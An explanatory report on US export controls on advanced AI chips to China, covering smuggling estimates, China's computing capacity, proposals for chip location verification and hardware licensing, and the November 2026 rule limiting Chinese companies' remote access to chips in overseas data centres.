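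The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China since 2019, and in 2023 it added the best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The act would cover most of the remaining DUV machines and give allied governments eight months to adopt matching rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If negotiations failed, the US would apply its own controls to the allies' companies. Negotiators in Congress dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, and toolmakers would instead need American permission.

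The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or other monitoring of exported chips. When lawmakers began moving to add all three bills to the defence bill in July, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has directly counted smuggled chips, so researchers start from the cases that come to light. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. In October they arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers were diverted through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026),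 a proposal for tracking chips, describes that case and an earlier one in Los Angeles in which the alleged exports went on for almost three years. Investigators worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records long after the chips had gone.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, published one of the first careful estimates of chip smuggling to China, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They fed public evidence into a probabilistic model and concluded that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). As one check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400, which implied that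 around 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. CNAS (2025) calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several dealers may advertise the same stock, and some may have none.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and larger estimate. Indictments and press investigations alone pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

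Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to an analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Exporters hiding where their servers were going would produce a gap like this. But the gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' customs offices often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a third country.

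US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, in 2024 over possible export violations, and the case is unresolved. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, The Business Times reported.

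Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in testimony to Congress on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to a lawmaker who was present. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, he maintained in writing that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Whether Nvidia knew matters legally, and export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

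### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI's smuggling figures also allow a rough estimate of China's total AI computing power. If nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents were about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, then it had bought legally or made about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled gives a total of roughly 1.9 million at the end of 2025, about four times what Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's Indiana campus alone. Across the 90% range for smuggling, the total runs from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, and the smuggled share from a fifth to more than half. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

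An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the million H200s possible under full use of the January 2026 rule could have added more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. A change in US review policy can therefore have a larger effect than years of customs enforcement.

The totals are uncertain because China's big computing sites have become harder to track. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that its database captured only 10 to 20% of the country's AI computing performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, the US government cannot know how China is using compute or how its companies get around the existing rules.

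China's production of AI chips has grown quickly, at least in units. US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. IDC's figures for Nvidia and Huawei in the Chinese market imply that Huawei shipped about 560,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. The figures are not strictly comparable, since IDC may be counting less powerful chips that the officials left out. Even so, the controls do not appear to have stopped Huawei from expanding.

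Quality is a bigger problem for Huawei than volume. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to make Huawei's Ascend 950 processor on DUV machines because it cannot buy anything better. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on each silicon wafer, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC therefore uses about twice as many wafers for each working chip. An analyst at the broker Bernstein believes Chinese manufacturers cannot make their circuits any smaller with the machines they have. They also have almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and the US restricts its export too.

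BISI, a British research institute, cites an estimate that the US would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China if it exported no chips there. The estimate assumes no legal sales or smuggling, so it is a better guide to what a perfectly enforced ban might achieve than to the present gap.

### Do the controls slow China or help Huawei?

The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, even though some get around them. The behaviour of Chinese companies is good evidence of this, since they would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent chips in Malaysia if they could get equally good ones from Huawei. Smuggled chips also presumably come with a markup and no reliable repairs.

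It is much less clear that the controls have held back Chinese AI itself. China's open-weight models lag the best American models by a few months, far less than the difference in hardware would suggest. Developers can make up for missing chips by training more efficiently or by distilling other companies' models. Nobody knows how much further along Chinese AI would be with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, so the size of the lag doesn't show whether the controls achieved a lot or very little.

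Critics of the controls, including Huang, say that they give Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its products. Some of the customers Nvidia lost have bought chips elsewhere. Chinese toolmakers have gained too. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But the controls can account for only part of that growth, because Beijing was promoting its own chip industry well before October 2022 and would probably have kept doing so if Nvidia had stayed in the market.

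The cost to foreign companies is easier to see. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. ASML earned 19% of its revenue there in the first nine months of 2026, and other makers of chipmaking tools depend on China even more. Losing Chinese sales is partly a security concern, because they help pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead of Chinese rivals.

A ban on Nvidia's chips helps Huawei by sending it Chinese customers, while a ban on advanced lithography machines restricts how many good chips SMIC can make for Huawei. A government that banned only Nvidia's chips would increase demand for Huawei's chips without limiting their supply. This is the best argument for the MATCH Act, especially now that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

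But DUV machines make many things besides AI processors. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and household electronics, and without new machines it could not produce more of them. Hindustan Times also reports a lithography specialist's warning that if ASML stopped servicing machines already in China, a Chinese competitor could take over the work, hire ASML's local staff and study the machines from the inside. Congress's decision to allow servicing under licence reduces that risk if American officials grant the licences.

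## Can a chip be monitored after it has been sold?

US export officials usually don't know where a chip is once it leaves the country. Regular checks on each chip's location would let them detect smuggling much earlier than they can from shipping and payment records. The leading proposal for these checks is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

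The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. One check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it. Only a holder of the key can produce the signature, but the server can verify it.
3. The chip sends the signature back, and the server stops the timer.
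4. The server verifies the signature and converts the round-trip time into the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A round trip of 30 milliseconds narrows down the location much less, because a circle with a 3,000 km radius around Singapore includes both Malaysia and southern China. Servers in several cities give several circles, and the chip must be in the area where they all overlap.

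Real signals take longer than the formula assumes, because cables rarely follow straight lines, and network equipment and the signing itself add time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. The chip may therefore be closer than the calculated limit, but never farther away. A smuggler can make a chip look more distant by delaying its answer, but can't make a chip in Shenzhen look close to Singapore. Routing the message through a computer in Singapore would not help, because the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

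This is the main advantage over satellite positioning, which is more precise but easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

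A quick answer proves only where the key is. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could install it on a computer in Singapore, which would answer the challenges while the chip worked in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) instead proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

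A slow or missing answer proves even less. The chip may be in China, but it could also be broken, on a bad connection, or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. Officials would have to treat the delay or silence as a lead to investigate.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Only the cloud operator's records could show which.

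### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills before Congress, would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. It does not prescribe signal delay. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical checks. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

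The bill does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area, according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it. Officials might therefore learn that a chip was in Shenzhen and have no way to turn it off.

There are three main ways to comply:

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
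|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Servers can repeat the check often, at little cost | The chip needs a network connection and a key that stays secret |
| Site inspection | Inspectors can count the chips and check serial numbers, even in an offline data centre | Visits take a lot of labour, and an owner can move chips between them |
| Company attestation | A signed statement costs almost nothing | A company involved in smuggling can lie |

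Attestation is the weakest of these methods. In the Californian case from October 2026, prosecutors alleged that the servers got out on false paperwork. The value of inspections depends on their timing. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that the bill should call for random or short-notice audits, like those nuclear inspectors carry out, instead of "periodic" ones. An owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to fill the empty racks.

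CSET's September 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*, compared the costs. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, explains the method in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The study reviewed five kinds of check: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and signal delay. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four of its criteria, which were that a check be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

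The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. Because this held in every scenario, the result is less sensitive to any one assumption, such as how many chips smugglers move, which nobody knows. But real smugglers may be more inventive than the simulated ones. Feldgoise said that signal delay has serious limitations and that inspectors should follow up on the leads it produces. CSET recommends that the government initially accept any method that meets its four criteria.

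The IAPS paper estimated that a software-only system for these checks, with a few dozen servers around the world, would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The alleged diversion in the Californian case alone was worth over 300 times that amount. Following up on alerts would probably cost more than producing them, and the export-control agency BIS, which would do much of that work, is already badly short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

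### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

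Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia already has a product with much of the needed capability. It announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, Infobae reports. Installation was optional at first. The tool has been generally available for free since May 2026.

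TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that customers using Fleet Intelligence install open-source software on their servers. The software collects data about the chips without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), these data include power use, temperature and network delay, and a certificate built into the chip signs them. TecnoAndroid says the tool cryptographically checks a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without that check.

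On 30 November 2026, a day before Huang's closed-door interview with House lawmakers, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. BIS could then use the tool during audits to verify the identity and location of the neoclouds' chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or disclosed any penalties for refusing.

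Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but TecnoAndroid notes that this figure does not show how well the tool would catch diverted chips. The new requirement also applies only to neocloud buyers.

Nvidia's product is strong evidence that tracking is feasible when a customer cooperates. It is much less clear how well tracking works against a customer that wants to cheat. A smuggler would not install the software, and nobody would notice unless Nvidia or BIS kept a list of which chips each customer should have. IAPS recommended combining location checks with a central chip registry for similar reasons.

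### Licences that a chip has to renew

Some proposals would go further and control what a chip does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the engineering behind 20 such mechanisms and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings reflect one researcher's reading of published work, but where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research.

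Under an operating licence, each chip would need a digitally signed certificate from an authority. The certificate would expire after a set time, and the chip would slow down or stop unless it was renewed. One design from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences for advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting.

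The most detailed hardware design that Ansari reviewed, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables that circuitry until it receives a new licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

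Ansari doubts that such small blocks could resist a determined attacker. An owner can measure the chip's power use to work out secret keys, or disturb its voltage when it checks a licence. Protecting against these attacks takes extra circuitry. A government laboratory could edit the circuits directly, though not on thousands of chips at a reasonable cost. Ansari therefore thinks the aim should be to make tampering more expensive than compliance for most owners, and to ensure that tampering by a government leaves evidence inspectors can find.

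Hardware licences that can withstand such attacks still need research and development. Ansari considers remote shutdown politically speculative. A foreign hospital or army would have to trust that Washington would never withhold a licence during a dispute, and that nobody would steal the key that signs the licences. It might help to require several governments to agree before a shutdown, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

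### Limits on how chips connect

A milder approach is to let a chip run at full speed but limit its links to other chips. BIS once asked for comments on a proposal to keep links to chips outside a preapproved group below one gigabyte per second. A buyer could still run a model across the chips in a group to answer users' questions, but could not easily combine many groups into a cluster for frontier training.

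Training exchanges so much data that the limit would slow it down. Sending the 130 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 65 billion weights over a single link at that speed would add more than two minutes to every training step.

Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative and limits on a data centre's cabling and size as near-term. Nobody has published an analysis of what link speed would block frontier training but still allow ordinary scientific computing, which also needs fast links. Developers are also finding ways to train with far less communication, so the limit could fail to stop the people it targets while still slowing everyone else.

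### Records of a training run

Regulators currently have to rely on developers' own reports of how much computing power they used to train a model. A developer could instead keep records that let an inspector check the claim:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and notes which data came next.
2. The chip's firmware computes a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
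3. The inspector later picks a few stretches of the run at random, starts from the saved weights, and repeats the training on the recorded data.
4. If the result matches the next saved copy closely enough, that part of the record is probably genuine.

If a run were divided into 1,000 equal stretches, repeating ten of them would take about 1% of the original computing power. But a genuine record of one run does not rule out another run on undeclared chips. The inspector would also need to know where the developer's other chips were and sample their logs.

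The method would expose a developer's most valuable secrets, its weights and training data. Cryptographic proofs could confirm compliance without revealing them, but they are too slow at this scale, so one proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Another is to put a separate processor beside the AI chip to record what the chip does and report only whether that activity complied with the rules. This processor would sit in a sealed case that erases its secrets if anyone opens it. Ansari rates both proposals as requiring research and development. The sealed processor's designers are confident that some version would work, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security.

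### Foreign trust and chips already sold

Even location tracking creates diplomatic problems. In the summer of 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss alleged security risks in the H20 and American plans for tracking chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Friendly countries may also dislike sending data about their machines to an American company for use in American audits. Open-source software helps a little, because customers can check what it collects, but they still have to trust whoever receives the data. Locks and licences require much more trust, and they give foreign buyers a stronger reason to choose a Chinese chip.

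AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how Nvidia could add location checks to many existing chips with a firmware update. The hundreds of thousands of chips already in China illegally would presumably never get the update, since their owners have no reason to install it.

Mechanisms that need new circuitry can't be added to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chipmakers to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme started at the end of 2026 would therefore reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and older chips would still work without a licence.

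## What can data-centre and cloud operators see and stop?

A data-centre operator can already cut off a customer in minutes, while reliable locks inside chips may be years away. The operator also knows how many chips each customer rents and who pays for them. Since November 2026 the United States has relied on this knowledge to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

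### Four roles for an operator

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. They define compute providers as companies that supply large amounts of computing power, even if only to their own AI teams. Businesses in other industries already play this role. Banks check customers' identities and block illicit payments, and airlines keep passenger records and deny some people boarding.

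The paper gives providers four roles. As securers, they protect buildings and networks so that nobody steals a developer's weights or shuts down a model that essential services depend on. As record keepers, they record who used how much computing power so that investigators can trace an incident to a real company. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether a training run stayed below a reporting threshold. As enforcers, they refuse service to a developer that lacks a required licence, or shut down a system that has started to spread like a computer worm.

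Developers have good reason to welcome the security role, since they don't want their weights stolen. Enforcement is much harder, because a cloud company would have to act against a customer that may pay it billions of dollars a year. Cutting off a developer would also take down every product that runs on its model, such as a bank's chatbot, unless the developer had spare capacity elsewhere.

### What an operator can learn without reading customer data

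Operators collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep machines running. The table shows how far it goes.

| What the operator can record | What it can work out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours rented | The most computing power the customer could have used | Whether the customer did one large training run or many small jobs |
| Power use and chip activity | How hard the chips worked | What they were calculating |
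| Traffic between chips | Whether thousands of chips were working on one job | What was in the training data and what the model learned |
| Traffic to and from the outside | Whether the system was probably answering users | Who those users were and what they wanted |
| Payment details | Which company pays | Whether that company is acting for another |

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they averaged 40% of that speed, according to the activity data, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator can check a developer's report of its training compute against this figure without seeing any code.

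A provider can also make a good guess at the type of work a customer is running. In pre-training, chips run hard day and night and exchange corrections after every step. In inference, activity rises and falls with demand, and answers go out to users continuously. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to tell the two apart, but they list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer could add pauses or fake traffic to disguise the work, though this would waste expensive chip time. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and then trains on the graded results, is harder to classify because the same job contains both kinds of work.

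Hardware data cannot show whether a developer trained a model on virus genomes or ran a promised safety test. To check either today, an operator would need access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing is one possible solution. The chip encrypts the customer's work so that the operator can't read it, and signs a statement of which program ran. A developer could then prove, without revealing the model's weights, that it had run a particular test. Heim and colleagues say this use needs more research.

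### Checking who the customer is

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a know-your-customer rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to American customers that use frontier-scale computing power, since an American developer can also build a dangerous system.

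Identity checks have since returned through export licences. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS required licence applicants to list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. This applied only to licence applicants, and many Chinese companies could get computing power without a licence. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy advanced chips. The subsidiary could usually rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre without one. BIS had previously advised that supplying computing power was not an export because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

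Renting had become a major source of AI computing power for China. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could provide about a third of the country's supply by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

### How the November 2026 rule works

Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The list includes Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters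 in China, wherever the subsidiary is. BIS decides applications case by case.

Suppose the operator of a data centre in Norway bought 5,000 H100s for European customers, and in 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the deal needs a licence even though no chip will move. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and WilmerHale notes that this makes the operator responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

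The operator could not avoid the rule by providing 600 chips in Norway and 400 in Sweden if the two sites shared work, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Holland & Knight describes these as separate sites whose physical or digital connections let them operate as one pooled resource. The operator also could not avoid the rule by renting the chips to a Norwegian start-up that was training a model for the Chinese company. The rule covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a company on the list, so the operator has to find out what some of its customers' customers are doing.

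Chip and server suppliers do much of the checking. They must get information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law also includes awareness that something is highly probable. When a supplier ships without a licence, it must warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one.

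Data centres that already provide this much computing power to companies from listed countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which legal prohibition an operator would break by continuing without one. BIS's practical threat is to restrict the operator's future chip supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

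The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems. A data centre can provide more than 12 million TPP if the customer uses all of it to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten found that the exemption contradicts the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days. The exemption is also hard to police, because training a large recommender and training a chatbot can both keep many chips busy for weeks. An operator that doesn't read customer data may have to rely on the customer to say which one it is training.

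BIS says an older control already covered a Chinese company that rented more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia seems to have had a similar threshold in mind in early November, when it told operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The new limit is much stricter for a large site. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Chinese companies could rent 4,900 under Nvidia's policy, more than six times the number that now triggers a licence requirement.

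### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 of them. For Nvidia's newer chips it is about 330, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The amount of arithmetic is the same in both cases. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training runs rarely get close to peak speed. At 40% utilisation, 90 days of work comes to:

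7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The next table shows how long other amounts of training would take at the same rate.

| Training job | FLOP | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B, which Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens | about 5.5 × 10²³ | 21 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
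| The EU's threshold for extra duties on the most capable models | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| The reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 10²⁶ | more than 10 years |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but used only 37 billion on each token. The figure in the table is based on those 37 billion weights and the 14.8 trillion tokens the model trained on. Developers who train with 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek partly did, could finish in as little as half the time.

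A Chinese company could therefore use a cluster just below the threshold to build a model of the kind that was impressive two years ago, or to fine-tune a much better open-weight model. It could not train a competitor to the best models of late 2026 from scratch quickly enough to be useful. Anthropic's Indiana campus alone had more than 650 times the cluster's computing power at the end of 2025.

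The threshold limits inference too. If 750 H100s ran a 65-billion-weight model at 10% of their peak speed, they would process about 34 million tokens a minute. That is enough for a sizeable business, but only about a thousandth of the traffic through Google's APIs.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence. A low threshold makes it harder to assemble a frontier cluster from small rentals, but it also covers ordinary businesses, such as a Chinese carmaker that rents 800 H100s in Germany to work on driving software.

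### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS has clear authority over chip exports. Its authority over a foreign company that rents out chips it already owns is much less certain, because renting looks like a service. The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's powers to remote access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. The firm thinks BIS's earlier support for the bill suggests that BIS believed it needed the change. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

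BIS partly avoids the problem by defining a change in who uses the computing power as a transfer of the chips. A court might accept that for a new shipment to a data centre with Chinese customers, but not for chips that have already been in Norway for two years. If so, the rule would still limit new supply, but customers could still rent computing power that is already abroad.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to process the licences. The rule took effect before the public could comment, but comments are open until 19 January 2027,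 so BIS may still change it.

Chinese companies expect it to hurt their business. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. Alibaba warned that it could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. These statements fit the estimate that rented chips were becoming a large part of China's supply, although executives sometimes blame regulators for their own delays.

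### Ways around the checks

The easiest way around the November rule may be to rent from several unrelated companies. BIS counts computing power at one data centre or across linked ones, so ten independent operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer without crossing the threshold. The developer would then have 7,000 chips for experiments, inference or generating training data. If it connected them for a single training run, the sites would arguably become linked, but each operator would see only its own share. BIS would need records from all ten to notice the pattern, and the rule does not set up a shared register of customers. Renting this way suits many small jobs better than one very large one, because training across distant sites is slower and harder than training in one place.

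Foreign clouds are a problem for any scheme that one country runs alone. Heim and colleagues warn that developers will move to places with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. The US rule applies wherever the chips are, so a developer could not escape it by moving from a Norwegian operator to a Kenyan one. But a data centre with only Huawei chips would probably fall outside it, and an operator that lies about its customers is hard to catch from Washington. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or trade blacklisting.

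Section 744.24 also seems not to cover chips rented inside the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as applying to operators of data centres outside the country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia apparently falls outside it, although the 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies identify such customers.

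Customer checks do little about developers that own their data centres. When Google trains Gemini on its own chips, it is both customer and operator. Heim and colleagues argue that developers should not escape the rules by classifying their work as internal, and would require them to keep the same records as a commercial cloud. But these developers would still be reporting on themselves, which is the problem an independent operator was supposed to solve. A regulator would need outside auditors or its own inspectors to check them. This is a major limit on what cloud oversight can achieve, because the largest technology companies own so much of the world's AI computing power.

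Privacy problems are easier to manage if the rules stay narrow. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep only high-level data, and only on customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That would exclude almost every business that uses a cloud. Even so, a competitor who saw how many chips a developer uses, and when, could infer that a new model is coming. Foreign governments may also avoid American clouds if they expect the US government to see their records. The November rule is less intrusive in one way, because it relies mainly on ownership and the amount of computing power. But renting 750 H100s for 90 days costs only a few million dollars at two or three dollars per chip-hour, so the rule's checks apply to much smaller customers than Heim and colleagues had in mind.

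### Power and permits

A new data centre usually needs land, building permits and a grid connection, so officials learn about a big site months or years before it opens, when they still have the most power to set conditions. In principle, they could make a permit depend on security standards, reports of installed chips or access for inspectors. But local planners and electricity companies mostly deal with noise, water and power bills, and few would know how to assess an AI developer.

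Power demand is useful only for finding large sites. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, the 750 that trigger the November rule draw less than one megawatt. They could easily share a building with ordinary servers, and nobody would find them by looking at grid applications.

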